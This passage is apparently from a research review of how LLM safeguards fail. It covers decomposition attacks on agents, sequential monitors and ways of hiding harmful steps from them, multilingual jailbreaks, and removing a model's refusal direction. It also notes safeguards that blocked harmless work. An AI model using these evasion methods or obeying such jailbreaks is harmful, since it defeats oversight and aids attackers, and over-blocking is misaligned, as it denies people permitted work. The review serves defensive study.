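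The tests covered eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, and 483 cases. The attack succeeded 80.0% of the time on the first turn and 91.2% by the third. Only Magistral Small ended below 90%, at 77.8%, mostly because it was not capable enough to complete the task. No model refused more than 4% of the time.

The earlier steps in the chain contribute less to the attack's success than these figures suggest. On 390 of the cases, a single request for the final action succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full attack. The full attack also allowed up to three turns instead of one, so extra tries probably account for part of the gap. The test therefore measures, in large part, how readily agents do something damaging when the request sounds routine.

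The attacker also had full knowledge of the tools and data in the simulated environments. Li and colleagues ran a smaller test with a real file system and browser, where the attacker had to find out what was there. On 32 tasks with GPT-4.1, the attack succeeded 35.5% of the time with a prepared chain and 12.5% without one. An outsider would probably succeed much less often than the headline figure.

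Telling the agent to look for this kind of harm gave only brief protection. When GPT-4.1 was instructed to weigh the benefits and harms of each tool call in light of the whole conversation, the attack's success rate on the first turn fell from 87.4% to 58.6%, but by the third turn it was back up to 86.7%. With guidelines drawn from earlier attacks in the same environments, the final success rate was lower, at 78.1%.

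Attackers' final success rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points when they knew the exact text of the defence, because they stopped letting the conversation lead naturally to the last step. Instead, they tried to argue their way past the instructions, for example by calling the request hypothetical, which gave the agent more reason to refuse.

The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, but Kothamasu and colleagues' results on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 suggest that newer agents are still vulnerable to well-split tasks, at least when each part arrives in a new conversation.

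### Monitors that read the whole sequence

An agent that checks itself has to help the user and judge the user at the same time. A sequential monitor is a separate model that only judges, and it considers all the steps so far together. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* argues for such a monitor, using 50 harmful agent tasks that include fraud, harassment and disinformation. Splitting the tasks into harmless-looking parts cut GPT-4o's refusal rate from 50% to 10%, and GPT-4o still completed most of the work. Leading models acting as monitors could tell harmful sequences from harmless ones with up to 86% accuracy.

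*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* uses DecomposedHarm, a much larger collection of 4,634 tasks for agents, image generators and question-answering systems. Each task has a version split into harmless-looking parts. The split versions succeeded an average of 87% of the time on GPT-4o. That model is from 2024, so the collection is now more useful for testing monitors than for judging how vulnerable current agents are.

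An ordinary filter M gives the latest step x_t a score M(x_t). A sequential monitor repeats the following calculation at every step t:

s_t = M(x₁, x₂, …, x_t), and stop the agent if s_t ≥ τ

Here s_t is the monitor's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely it is that the steps so far serve a harmful purpose, and τ is a threshold that the developer chooses. Suppose τ is 0.5 and the monitor meets the requests about the ZIP archive. The scores might look like this:

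| Step | Score by itself | Score with all earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| Compress the document | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Delete the original | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Delete all ZIP files | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Context makes deleting the original look safer, because a copy exists, but makes deleting the archives look much worse. Only the sequential monitor stops the agent. It has to score the tool call before the software runs it, because a later warning would not restore the document. If only the last step in a chain reveals the purpose, the monitor can detect it only at that step.

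Rereading everything at each step takes a lot of computation. Over T steps, the monitor reads T(T + 1)/2 steps in total, so in a 20-step task it reads 210 steps instead of 20. Storing intermediate results can avoid some of the repetition, but the monitor still needs to use little computation.

The monitor in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* is a small model with a carefully written prompt. It stopped 93% of attacks, more than either the safety filter Llama Guard 4 or OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. It also cut costs by 90% and delay by 50%.

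An attacker can try to hide harmful steps among many unrelated ones. In the 50-task study, this drastically reduced the monitors' accuracy. Better prompts and groups of monitors did not reliably help, and more capable models were not necessarily better monitors. But the lightweight monitor remained robust when researchers mixed split tasks with many random ones and used an automated attacker. The paper calls defending against such attacks "surprisingly easy".

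That seems too optimistic as a general conclusion, because the two studies disagree about how much a good prompt helps, and a prompt that works on one collection of attacks may work less well on another. Li and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 summarise the user's goal over the whole conversation before it acted, and the attack still succeeded 87.0% of the time by the third turn. They take this as evidence that reading the full sequence is not enough. But it is weaker evidence against a separate monitor, because the model writing the summary was also doing the user's work and the attacker could adapt to its replies.

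The 93% figure also doesn't measure how often a monitor would interrupt legitimate work. A monitor that stopped every agent would catch 100% of attacks. False alarms add up over a long task, as they do for a detector that checks every screenshot. Raising τ reduces them but lets more attacks finish.

Some honest work will also look just like an attack. An administrator may compress old files, delete the originals and later delete the archives because a backup exists on another server. The monitor has only the conversation, which doesn't show that the backup exists. Asking the administrator to confirm that there is another copy would be better than ending the task, but an attacker could also say yes. Using software to check the backup server directly would be more reliable.

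### Current models in long conversations

The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how a well-defended model from September 2026 handles gradual escalation. For each test, Anthropic's policy experts describe a simulated user's persona, goal and tactics. Claude Opus 4.6 plays this user, and a conversation counts as a success only if the tested model responds appropriately throughout. The grading rules differ between kinds of harm, so Anthropic warns against comparing scores from one kind to another.

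A new set of tests covers influence operations, such as creating networks of fictitious citizens to post online. It has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, in which the simulated user gradually reveals the deception. Many of the requests look like ordinary work, such as editing text or fixing code. Partial help towards a harmful outcome counts as a failure. This makes sense because the attacker can use each partial answer to ask for more.

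In long conversations without a system prompt or outer safeguards, Fable 5.1 did about as well overall as its predecessor, Mythos 5, but worse on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. The safety instructions in the system prompt for Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, narrowed these gaps.

The expert reviewers found that the model usually still refused the most harmful steps, even when it had helped too much with other parts. In one influence operation, it wrote legitimate campaign messages but refused to produce the posting schedule and account histories that would have made the accounts look independent.

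They also found that the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation. Both weaknesses help a patient attacker. The model was also slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to speak as an extremist once the user described the request as an academic or historical exercise. Anthropic says these patterns were not widespread, but even a rare lapse can matter in a long conversation because each turn gives the attacker another try.

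Fable 5.1 showed a related fault in single replies framed as a way to reduce harm, where it tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. Without a system prompt, it gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful single requests, compared with 99.53% on claude.ai. Anthropic grades these tests strictly, and many of the failed replies discouraged the harmful activity. Even so, the practical details could give an attacker something to ask about next.

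Other recent Claude models have improved but show similar weaknesses. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, raises concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in a conversation than previous models did. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that Claude Opus 5 sometimes accepted an innocent-sounding explanation in child safety tests and refused only once the bad intent became clear. The small Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, responded appropriately throughout 99% of long conversations about election abuse without a system prompt and 98% on claude.ai, up from 93% and 87% for its predecessor, Haiku 4.5.

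Anthropic has also tested its cybersecurity safeguards against an automated attacker that can rewind a conversation after a block, much as Crescendo's program deleted refused questions. The attacker can split a task into small steps and has up to 400 turns. It completed most of its tasks against Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, but only 5% of them against Fable 5, which has much stricter classifiers. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

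The classifiers seem to respond to combinations of steps as well as single requests. The security company 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get past them on a ransomware task and failed. Anthropic says the testers found that the classifiers detected an attack being assembled once enough of its pieces appeared together. A sequential monitor should work this way, but the finding comes from one kind of task.

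Fable 5.2 followed in November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi noticed some slippage in the model's results on harmful requests, but considered most rates still very high and suspected that the grading rules were sometimes at fault. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the new model's safeguards blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's in early testing, and that Anthropic considers them equally robust. If Anthropic is right, most of the blocks that disappeared were probably stopping harmless work.

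## How much weaker safeguards are in low-resource languages

Attackers can also translate a harmful request into a language in which the model has had little training to refuse. In 2023, translation alone got past GPT-4's safeguards most of the time. By 2025, the best commercial models rarely gave harmful answers to plain translated requests, but a jailbreak that failed in English could still work in another language.

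### Sorting languages by how much text they have

Researchers usually sort languages into tiers by how much digital text exists in them. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) call a language low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Afrikaans and Swahili each make up 0.0095%, Zulu makes up 0.0011% and Xhosa makes up 0.0007%.

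A language can have many speakers but little text for a model to learn from. Cantonese has more than 85 million native speakers, but it is mainly spoken and has no standard written form. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, found only one open model whose documentation listed Cantonese as supported. When they used software to translate test questions into Cantonese, the translations often slipped into Mandarin.

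The tiers are also rough. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) puts Swahili in its lowest group, while *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) puts it in the third of four tiers, alongside Turkish and Hindi. Even a language's share of web text can mislead. Afrikaans and Swahili have equal shares, but Google Translate handled Afrikaans much better in Marx and Dunaiski's study. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely an English text matches the original after being translated into the other language and back, Afrikaans scored 0.67 and Swahili 0.52. Afrikaans is close to Dutch, which probably helps.

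### The translation experiment and its first results

In the basic experiment, researchers translate harmful English requests into another language, usually with software, and send them to a model. They translate the answers back into English, and a person or another model judges whether each one is harmful. The safety gap is the difference between the share of harmful answers in that language and the share in English. An error at any step distorts this measurement. A mistranslated request may no longer be harmful, and a judge may mistake gibberish for compliance.

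*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies of this kind. In one of the earliest, Yong and colleagues reported in 2023 that translating requests into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for widely used languages. That year, Deng and colleagues introduced MultiJail, a set of just over 300 harmful requests translated into languages such as Thai, Bengali and Swahili. They found that harmful output was about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 83% of the Swahili requests.

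Those results are now out of date. Marx and Dunaiski sent 47 MultiJail requests to seven commercial models from 2024 and 2025, in English and four African languages. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the requests in any language, reaching 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. English had the lowest rate on every model, but the effect of language was not statistically significant. With only 47 requests, the test could easily have missed a moderate gap.

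### Plain requests and jailbreaks in ten languages

Atil and colleagues ran a broader comparison of six models in ten languages. They sent each model 200 harmful requests, first as plain questions and then with two jailbreaks. One rewrites the request as a logical formula. The other is a prompt template that combines rules against refusing with extra text, in a version its creators had tuned on GPT-4o. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for four of the models, with and without the template.

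| Model and form of request | English | Chinese | Turkish | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain | 4.0% | 5.5% | 6.0% | 8.0% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o, template | 15.0% | 32.5% | 5.0% | 82.0% | 37.5% | 38.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, plain | 6.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, template | 0.0% | 45.0% | 44.0% | 13.0% | 47.5% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, plain | 2.0% | 3.5% | 12.5% | 15.5% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
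| Qwen2.5 14B, template | 99.5% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain | 6.0% | 15.0% | 46.5% | 54.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, template | 94.5% | 85.0% | 90.5% | 72.5% | 81.0% | 60.0% |

On plain requests, language made almost no difference to the two closed models. One percentage point equals only two requests, so the small differences in their rows mean little. The open models had large gaps between languages, and Llama 3.1 8B was about eight times as likely to give an unsafe answer in Telugu as in English.

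With the template, however, Sonnet 4 gave no unsafe answers in English but many in Chinese, Turkish and Swahili. Asked how to disable the GPS tracker on a rental scooter, it refused in English but gave step-by-step instructions in Turkish. Chinese has an enormous amount of training text, so a shortage of text can't be the whole explanation. Sonnet 4 seems to have learned to recognise this kind of trick mainly in English.

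On the two open models, the template worked best in English and worst in Telugu. Atil and colleagues suggest that models follow strange instructions better in languages they know well. Their scoring may also contribute to this gap, because it leaves out invalid answers, so a model that responds to the Telugu template with nonsense looks safe. Lemofouet and colleagues summarise this study as finding that low-resource languages remain more vulnerable to jailbreaks, but that is true of only some of the models.

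Native speakers checked 100 of the judge's labels in each of nine languages and agreed with them reasonably well. Agreement ranged from 0.70 in Bengali to 0.86 in English, where 1 is perfect. Atil and colleagues had not yet found a Swahili speaker, so the labels behind the high Swahili figures are unchecked.

They also tried a defence that prompts the model to check that its own answer is safe. On Sonnet 4 it almost eliminated unsafe answers to the template in every language. On GPT-4o in Bengali it cut them from 82% to about 25%. Weaker models benefited much less, and on Qwen2.5 7B the rate of unsafe answers to plain English requests rose from 11.5% to about 27%. Languages that were less safe before the defence generally remained less safe after it.

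### Mixed languages and changed scripts

An attacker can also translate only part of a request, or write a language in an unusual alphabet. Ifebi and colleagues tested both with 385 harmful requests, 18 languages and three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared four methods:

- Plain translation puts the whole request into the other language.
- Code-switching translates only the words that make the request harmful. In a harmless version, "Where is the library?" becomes "Where is the maktaba?", with the Swahili word.
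- Transliteration translates the request and then changes its script, so that Russian "спасибо" becomes "spasibo".
- Repeated translation goes into the other language, back into English and out again, which leaves the slightly odd wording of machine-translated text.

With plain translation, the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B averaged about 8% in the five highest-resource languages and reached 97% to 100% in Zulu, Scottish Gaelic and Yoruba. On all three models, the rate changed most sharply between the second tier of languages, which includes Arabic and Korean, and the third.

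Transliteration was most effective in languages not normally written in Latin letters. In Hindi on Llama, plain translation succeeded 15% of the time, repeated translation 48% and transliteration 99%. In Korean on Aya Expanse 8B, a model built for multilingual use, the figures were 14%, 51% and 98%. Blocking Hindi in Latin letters would also block ordinary messages, because many people type it that way.

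The success of code-switching depended less on the language's tier. With Yoruba, it succeeded 82% of the time on Llama and 62% on Aya, and with Guaraní, it succeeded 46% of the time on Llama and 42% on Aya. Earlier attacks also mixed several languages in one request, and one succeeded 40% of the time on GPT-4. As Lemofouet and colleagues point out, mixing languages is normal in much of Africa, so a filter that treated it as suspicious would flag many honest users.

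Some of the *Minionese* results are hard to explain. On Qwen2.5 7B, plain translation succeeded 90% of the time in Scottish Gaelic and 75% in Yoruba, but transliteration never succeeded in either. Both languages already use the Latin alphabet, so converting them to Latin letters should change little except accents. Ifebi and colleagues attribute the drop to script. An error in the conversion or the scoring seems at least as likely, so the transliteration figures may be unreliable until someone rules that out.

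### How one model can score both 36% and 96%

Two studies tested Qwen2.5 7B in Swahili with harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard English collection. Ifebi and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 96%, and Atil and colleagues reported an unsafe rate of 36%.

Ifebi and colleagues counted any answer that their judge didn't classify as a refusal, while Atil and colleagues counted only answers that their judge classified as unsafe. If a model gave 4 refusals, 36 harmful answers and 60 irrelevant or confused ones, the first method would give 96% and the second 36%. The translations and the exact selection of requests also differed, so the real breakdown of answers is unknown, but the example shows that a large part of a reported safety gap could consist of useless answers.

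*Minionese* excludes incoherent answers using software that checks each answer's language, whether its characters are valid and whether it has at least 20 of them, but fluent nonsense passes all of these checks. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that tests can confuse a safety failure with a grammatical failure in languages a model barely knows.

Vij and colleagues give an example of such an answer. In a joint test by safety institutes and other government bodies from several countries, testers asked a model in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was someone's biological parent. It produced incomprehensible Telugu about a film star, then switched to English and wrote about Reykjavik and the birthplace of Reese Witherspoon. The model did not refuse, but it disclosed nothing about the man.

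Judges can also miss polite refusals. Vij and colleagues found that models answering in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct no. More often, though, their AI judge was too lenient, accepting answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. The judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, so the problem isn't limited to low-resource languages.

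Where evaluations disagreed, Vij and colleagues used the human judgement, which makes their safety results more dependable. They tested two open models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, and every language came within about 10 to 15% of English. The safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, where only about half the answers in Japanese, Korean and Swahili were acceptable on at least one model. On privacy, answers were acceptable less often in English than in other languages. On a smaller set of questions in Cantonese, the models failed only in Cantonese about as often as they failed only in English.

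These gaps are much smaller than those in *Minionese*, probably in part because the models were larger and the definition of failure was stricter. The joint test also included both harmless and harmful requests.

### Conversations with native speakers

Poor translation can also hide a weakness, because a garbled request may fail where a clear one would succeed. Marx and Dunaiski tested this with 55 conversations that had jailbroken models in English by approaching a harmful goal over several messages. First they sent machine translations of the messages in a fixed order. Then they asked native speakers to improve the opening message and continue the conversation in their own way for up to ten messages.

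| Language | Fixed messages, software translation | Native speakers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | 15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | 20.0 |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | 1.0 |
| Zulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | 12.7 |
| Xhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | 12.3 |
| Published average | 59.8% | 75.8% | 16.0 |

Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor. Some of their results support this, since the models gave more irrelevant and garbled answers in Zulu and Xhosa, and success rates closely followed translation quality. But success also rose by 15 points in English, where the original messages were used without translation. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from something else, such as people adapting to what the model had just said.

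The two columns also cover different models. The native speakers talked only to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok, while the percentages for fixed messages match totals over all seven models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the lowest overall rates. Leaving out Claude 3.5 Haiku would raise the average even if the native speakers were no more effective than the fixed messages.

The published average also overstates the increase. The 59.8% is a simple average, but the simple average of the five figures for native speakers is 72.1%, not 75.8%. The 75.8% probably gives more weight to Afrikaans, which had the highest success rate and the most conversations. Samples were small, and only one person tested Swahili. Individual skill also mattered a good deal, with success rates among Zulu speakers ranging from 29% to 79%.

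In these long conversations, switching from English to Swahili, Zulu or Xhosa gave an attacker no advantage. Even with native speakers, attack success rates in those languages were 25 to 30 points lower than in English. The models' main weakness was the gradual approach, which worked on most attempts in English.

### Agents in other languages

In *MAPS*, Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025) translated four sets of agent tasks into eleven languages, including German, Hebrew and Hindi. One set contains 400 security tasks that test whether attacks can make an agent misuse its tools. Over three runs with GPT-5 mini running the agent, attacks succeeded 32.7% of the time in English and an average of 47.3% in the other languages. With Qwen-2, the gap was 8.8 points. None of the languages has as little text available as Yoruba or Zulu, so these results don't show how large the gap is in such languages.

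Agents' accuracy on general assistant tasks also fell outside English, from 47.4% to 35.8%. Performance on mathematics and coding tasks hardly changed, because these tasks consist mostly of symbols or code, which are the same in every language.

Hofman and colleagues translated the security tasks back into English before the agent received them, to separate translation errors from other causes. The success rate fell to 40.4%, which closed about half the gap. They attribute the rest of the gap to limits in how agents reason across languages, but that explanation doesn't fit well here because the agent's instructions were in English. Two rounds of translation had probably changed the wording enough to affect the result, as repeated translation did in *Minionese*.

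The security result is also ambiguous, because Hofman and colleagues write in one place that they left the adversarial prompts unchanged, and in another that direct translations of English jailbreaks were enough to break the agents' safeguards. If the attack text stayed in English, the test shows that agents protect users less well when those users write in another language, but not that an attacker gains by switching languages.

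The safety institutes found a much weaker effect when they jointly tested agents in July 2025. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including Swahili and Telugu. The tasks involved fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In some, the user asked for something harmful; in others, the agent met a planted instruction; and others were harmless but easy to carry out unsafely. Overall, the agents were slightly safer in English, with a pass rate of about 40%, but only one of the two models showed this difference, and it was not consistent across kinds of risk.

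Refusing a harmless task counted as a failure, as did some technical failures on those tasks, so a pass rate of 40% doesn't mean that 60% of attacks succeeded. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed in execution. Translation added errors, because a name translated in the user's request might not match the one in the agent's tools. A broken tool can also stop an agent from doing harm, which makes the agent look safer than it is.

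Judging was harder than in the chatbot test. One AI judge disagreed with people in 15–36% of cases and the other in 23–41%, depending on the language, with the most disagreement in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The test was run only once per language, and a two-point difference amounted to about three tasks, so it could easily have missed a modest gap. *MAPS* has more security tasks and repeated runs, so it is better evidence that a gap exists, at least for the agents it covers. Another joint exercise might resolve the question, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026) found none published after this one.

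### Gaps in the available tests

None of the studies above tested a model released in 2026, and a developer's overall results can't fill that gap. Anthropic acknowledges that the quality of Claude Fable 5.1's output varies by language. It also tests the model's knowledge in other languages, but a model can answer exam questions well in a language without reliably refusing harmful requests in it. An overall refusal rate is also weak evidence of how reliably a model refuses in Yoruba or Zulu.

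Outside researchers have few ready-made tests to use instead. For African languages, Lemofouet and colleagues found only a handful, including one that measures how refusals weaken in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. Their review covers only studies written in English, so they may have missed local work.

Most tests in other languages are translations of English ones, which limits what they can find. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. This happened without an attacker. An English list of harmful requests would be unlikely to include a question about those products, so even a good translation of it would probably miss the failure.

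## Why alignment training carries over unevenly between languages

Developers build a model in stages, and a language with little digital text has too little data at nearly every stage. As a result, the finished model may not detect that a request in that language is harmful, or may detect it too weakly to refuse. Both failures can produce the same harmful answer, but they need different remedies.

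### Where a language runs short

The shortage begins with pretraining. Developers rarely publish the mix of languages in their pretraining data, so researchers estimate it from each language's share of Common Crawl. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) classifies a language as low-resource if its share is below 0.1%, the same limit Marx and Dunaiski use. Of the 23 languages in the study, Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba are low-resource. Ten, including English, Polish and Japanese, are high-resource, with shares above 1%, and seven, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean, fall in between.

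The next factor is the tokeniser, the software that converts text into tokens. Its vocabulary consists of sequences that were frequent in the text used to build it, so a common English word usually becomes a single token. The Amharic greeting ሰላም ("selam") has three characters, which computers store as nine bytes. A tokeniser with no entries for the Amharic script could need nine tokens for the word, and the model would have to learn its meaning from those fragments. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) observed in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* that Amharic breaks into more pieces than English. The models they tested often repeated the prompt in Amharic or produced corrupted script.

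Alignment training usually relies on preference data, which are pairs of answers labeled with the one that a person or another model preferred. HH-RLHF, a well-known public collection from Anthropic, is in English, so researchers who want it in Hausa or Igbo have to translate it. Companies disclose little about their own data. Meta, for example, didn't say which languages were in the safety data for the chat version of Llama 2. According to Oppong and colleagues, open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters have had no explicit safety training in African languages.

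Many developers use preference data to train a reward model, which then scores the main model's answers during further training. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, trained a reward model on the same preference data translated into several languages. It picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones. Guessing would give 50%, so a model that learns from these scores gets essentially random feedback in low-resource languages and only modestly reliable feedback in high-resource ones.

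The classifiers that judge finished text have similar gaps. *MULBERE* (Dunca, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) graded answers with a classifier validated only in English and found it inaccurate in Swahili and Amharic. Ifebi and colleagues avoided part of this problem by translating answers into English before passing them to WildGuard, an open safety classifier. A company that screens live traffic with an English-trained filter could expect similar errors and would have to translate every message to avoid them.

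### Understanding a request without refusing it

A model has to understand a request to answer it, but to refuse it, the model must also recognise it as a kind of request it was trained to refuse. Pretraining can teach a model a language well enough to understand requests, while alignment training, which is mostly in English, covers too little of that language for the model to recognise which ones to refuse. Wei and colleagues described this as mismatched generalisation.

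Oppong and colleagues found that Mistral, an open model, fulfilled a harmful request and answered in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so it had evidently understood the request.

Small models, however, often don't understand requests in lower-resource languages. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) asked models to summarise in English the goal of harmful requests. Four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters identified 99.2% of the goals when the requests were in English, but only 10.0–48.4% in four lower-resource languages. On average, 52.7% of their answers to requests translated into those languages were harmful, compared with 64.3% in English.

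When an answer was not harmful, it was a refusal 70.1% of the time in English but only 23.3–60.8% in six other languages. Many of the rest were failures to give a usable answer, so the lower rate of harmful answers doesn't mean that the models were more careful. If such a model gets better at a language without also getting better at refusing in it, it could become more dangerous in that language.

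### Measuring a refusal inside the model

Researchers can look for the missing connection in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They run many harmful and harmless requests through the model and record the activations at the same point each time. They then average each group and subtract:

r = average activations on harmful requests − average activations on harmless requests

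The result, r, is the refusal direction. To score a new request x with activations h(x), they project it onto that direction:

s(x) = h(x) · r / |r|

The dot means multiplying each number in h(x) by the matching number in r and adding the results. |r| is the length of r. A high score means the request resembles the harmful examples along this direction.

Suppose a model had only two activations and refused any request that scored above 4. Harmless English requests average (1, 1) and harmful ones average (5, 4), so r is (4, 3) and its length is 5. The score is 0.8 times the first activation plus 0.6 times the second. The table gives one harmful request and one harmless request, each translated from English into two other languages.

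| Request | Activations | Score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, harmful | (5, 3) | 5.8 | Refuses |
| English, harmless | (2, 2) | 2.8 | Answers |
| Language A, harmful | (3, 2) | 3.6 | Answers |
| Language A, harmless | (1, 0) | 0.8 | Answers |
| Language B, harmful | (1, 1) | 1.4 | Answers |
| Language B, harmless | (0.8, 1.2) | 1.36 | Answers |

In language A, the harmful request still scores well above the harmless one, but both scores are below the threshold. A threshold of 2 would separate the two correctly, but in English it would make the model refuse the harmless request. In language B, the scores are so close that no threshold would work reliably, and the model would first have to learn to tell the requests apart.

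Real activations contain thousands of numbers, and a real model has no fixed threshold. But the example helps explain how a model can understand a request and still fail to refuse it. The score measures only one direction, and other directions can hold information about what the user wants and how to provide it.

The direction also affects what a model does. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that chat models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests but largely stopped refusing when researchers removed this direction from their activations. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Both changes require white-box access to the model.

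### Weak signals and missing signals

Aziz and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The researchers calculated one direction in each model's internal activations from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in all 23 languages. In most languages, a random harmful request had more than an 85% chance of scoring above a random harmless one, even where the model rarely refused. But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

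To test whether the low scores mattered, Aziz and colleagues added the direction artificially. This restored many refusals in low-resource languages, although they had to add more of it than in English and the other high-resource languages. Some harmful requests still got an answer.

The study by Ifebi and colleagues also includes cases that resemble language B. They trained small classifiers to detect harm from the activations of three open models. The classifiers worked well in languages such as Turkish, Hindi and Swahili, including when the model complied with harmful requests. In Yoruba and Zulu, however, the classifiers performed close to chance in the models' later layers.

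Aziz and colleagues could still detect harm in Yoruba, and two of their three models were ones that Ifebi and colleagues also tested. The results may be compatible, because Aziz and colleagues measured at middle layers, before the point where Ifebi and colleagues report the collapse. A harm signal could exist halfway through the model and fade before it affects the answer.

### Whether languages share one refusal direction

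If a direction calculated from English also controls refusals in other languages, developers might be able to repair refusals in many languages with one tool. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested this in 14 languages, with 572 harmful requests in each. Removing the English direction made models comply with most harmful requests in every language. Directions calculated from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, usually raising compliance to around 90% or more.

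Wang and colleagues conclude that a model has the same refusal direction in the languages where it already refuses reliably. They attribute the remaining failures to how poorly models separate harmful from harmless requests outside English. They measured this separation with a silhouette score, which compares how close each request is to its own group with how close it is to the other group. On Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 for English and 0.22 for German.

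That explanation is incomplete. Yoruba scored 0.32, higher than German, yet the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues say the harmful requests in Yoruba formed a compact group but were poorly separated from the harmless ones. If so, the score is a weak guide to which languages are safe. How strongly harmful requests register along the refusal direction may matter more, as it does in the toy example.

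Oppong and colleagues reached a much less optimistic conclusion in August 2026. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and calculated the difference between harmful and harmless requests separately in each language. They then measured how much of the English direction that difference contained:

retained signal = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English) × 100%

If the table's rows for language A were that language's averages, the difference between them would be (2, 2). The dot product of (2, 2) with the English direction (4, 3) is 14, and the dot product of the English direction with itself is 25, so language A would retain 14/25, or 56%, of the signal. By the same calculation, language B, whose difference is (0.2, −0.2), would retain 0.8%.

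With literal translations, 11 of the 12 combinations of language and model in the study's main results retained less than 10% of the signal. The exception was Swahili on Llama, at 27%. Hausa retained about 1% on Qwen2.5, and the value for Amharic on Llama was negative, at −7.4%.

They also compared literal translations of harmful requests with versions that native speakers had adapted to local culture. The directions for the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996, where 1 means identical. Each comparison was within one language, so it shows that the model represents literal and localised Hausa requests similarly, but not that it represents Hausa and English requests similarly.

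The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Wang and colleagues changed a model's activations and observed the effects, while Oppong and colleagues only measured how strongly requests activated the refusal mechanism. A language can use the same refusal mechanism as English even if requests in that language hardly activate it. On Gemma 2 9B, removing the English refusal direction raised compliance in Yoruba from 57% to 87%, so the direction had been producing some refusals in Yoruba even though the model already complied with most requests.

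Wang and colleagues also limited their claim to languages in which models already refuse reliably, and warned that it might not extend to languages with extremely little data. Only one of their 14 languages, Yoruba, was clearly low-resource. Oppong and colleagues' evidence is therefore strongest against the broader claim that models have a single representation of harm that works in every language.

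Oppong's and Aziz's results are harder to reconcile. Oppong and colleagues found a negative retained signal, meaning that harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones, for Swahili on Qwen2.5 and for Amharic on Llama. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests generally scored higher in both languages on models from the same two families.

Several differences in method could explain this. Oppong and colleagues used an English direction and reported their main results at layer 16 of every model. Aziz and colleagues combined ten languages and chose the layer in each model where removing the direction changed refusals most. The two studies also used different requests, and a direction calculated from one collection may partly reflect its topics and style. A direction shown to change refusals is better evidence of whether the signal exists, so the below-10% figures probably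 understate the signal in some of these models.

### A test in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

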